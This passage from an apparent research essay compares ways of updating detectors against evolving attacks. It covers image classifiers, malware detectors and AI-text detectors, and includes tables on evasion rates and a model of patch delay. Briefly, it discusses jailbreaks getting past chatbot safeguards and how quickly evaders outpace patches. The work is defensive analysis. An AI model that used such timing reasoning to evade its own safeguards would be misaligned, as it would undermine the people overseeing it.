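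The experiment introduced four attacks one at a time on CIFAR-10. The first limits the total size of the pixel changes, the second warps the image, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth alters the colours. The table shows accuracy after the last update. "Replay" means that the update also uses old attacks, more often choosing those that cause more errors.

| Update | Unaltered images | Warped images | Worst of the four attacks | Hours for the last update |
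|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 90.4% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Replay | 86.6% | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Replay, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.4 |

Updating on the new attack alone made the classifier forget almost everything it had learned about warping two updates earlier. Replay prevented most of this loss, and the penalty reduced it further. Training from scratch on the most damaging of the four attacks reached 37.4% on the worst attack but took 61 hours. Dai and colleagues say in their ICML slides that each update is more than three times as fast as training from scratch.

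The penalty also helped before the classifier had seen a new attack. When the classifier had been trained on only the first attack, its accuracy on warped images was 2% without the penalty and 48% with it. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 89.4%. Preparing for unknown attacks can therefore reduce the errors that a later update has to fix.

But a patch can also reduce protection against attacks that nobody has found yet. Before the warping update, the classifier with the penalty got 34% of images right under the per-pixel attack, which it had not trained on. After updating with replay and the penalty, it got only 15% right. Even the final classifier got only about a third of images right under the worst attack, far below the 99% assumed for known strategies in the invented example. On the two other image collections tested, training from scratch worked better than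 updating.

### Malware detectors with monthly updates

Malware detectors are updated regularly because malware changes, but keeping up with ordinary change doesn't make a detector hard to evade. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adjusts its features so that old and new programs look alike. Each month, it trained on a fixed collection of older programs and 500 newly labelled ones, then had to detect the next month's malware. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared the month before.

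Li, Akil and Bertino used two attacks. One changes the detector's numerical input directly and requires full access to the detector. The other uses only the detector's scores to rewrite real programs so that they still work. They also hardened AdvDA by training it further on the output of one attack or the other. The table averages the results over five monthly updates and false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

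| Version of AdvDA | Evaded by direct changes | Evaded by rewriting | Undisguised malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.2 |
| Hardened against direct changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.9 |
| Hardened against rewriting, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.8 |
| Hardened against rewriting, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 |

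Hardening against one attack did not reliably protect against the other. The apparent drop from 12.9% to 10.2% is smaller than the variation between months, and some other versions hardened against direct changes did worse than the original. The direct changes might not correspond to any working program, so the 100% figures may overstate the danger from real malware.

The third row supports updating. Hardening on new malware alone took about half an hour of extra work each month and cut evasion by more than half, with almost no loss of detection. But the makers already had the attack program and could produce as many examples as they needed. Even with monthly updates, the detector still missed about 30% of undisguised malware, so a tuned detector may be much weaker on ordinary new attacks than on the invented one.

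### The delay before a patch

Suppose a new strategy appears every 90 days and immediately accounts for half of all attacks. The makers patch the tuned detector after $d$ days, and it then catches 99% of these attacks too. On average, the share of attacks that are still new to the detector is

$$q=0.5\times\frac{d}{90}$$

| Days before the patch | Attacks still new to the detector | Attacks the tuned detector catches |
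|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4% | 96% |
| 18 | 10% | 92% |
| 44 | 24% | 82% |
| 60 | 33% | 76% |

The agnostic detector catches more attacks if the patch takes longer than about 18 days. It also raises more false alarms, and when those are counted, it is better only if the patch takes longer than about 44 days.

Real patches can take longer than that. OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on 5 March 2026, and Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. Detection improved greatly with a new version of Pangram in May, about two to three months later. Nobody had designed GPT 5.4 to evade Pangram, and its makers could generate labelled examples from the day of release. (Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text at the time, perhaps because it tested longer texts or a different kind of writing.)

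Labeling is often the slowest part of an update because experts have to examine new malware before a detector can train on it. *Trident* (2026) describes this process as effective but costly and time-consuming. *ADAPT* (2025) warns that late labels leave users exposed for longer and proposes training on the detector's own predictions in the meantime, as Piet and colleagues did for jailbreaks. In a simulation with Android apps, *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) tested a drift detector, a program that triggers an update when the data change. The drift detector improved malware detection considerably when labels arrived immediately but worsened it when they arrived late, because the update then used outdated examples.

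The delay starts when evaders begin using a strategy, while the grace period defined by Dai and colleagues starts only when the detector's makers learn of it. The detector does not flag a successful evasion, so someone has to discover it another way. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise harmful answers after the chatbot has given them. That is reasonable for many jailbreaks, but there may be no such check for a student essay that passed as human-written.

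A determined evader won't wait 90 days either. If the evader needs $e$ days to find a new strategy after each patch and then uses it for every attack, the share of attacks that are new to the detector is

$$q=\frac{d}{d+e}$$

To keep this below 25%, the makers have to patch about three times as fast as the evader finds new strategies. If false alarms do no harm, they have to patch about nine times as fast. Automated searches like the one Ren and colleagues used make it harder to keep up. In *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026), a network-traffic classifier and an evader retrained in turn, and the evader still succeeded 43.5% of the time after four rounds, though the setting favoured it.

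These averages also treat every miss as equally bad. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, because the makers can then patch the system before the harm adds up. If a single answer from a chatbot could cause a disaster, a patch the next day would come too late. In the invented example, the agnostic detector misses 8% of attacks on the first attempt with a new strategy, while the tuned one misses 70%. But if the agnostic detector's misses are independent, an evader who makes ten attempts has a 57% chance of getting past it at least once.
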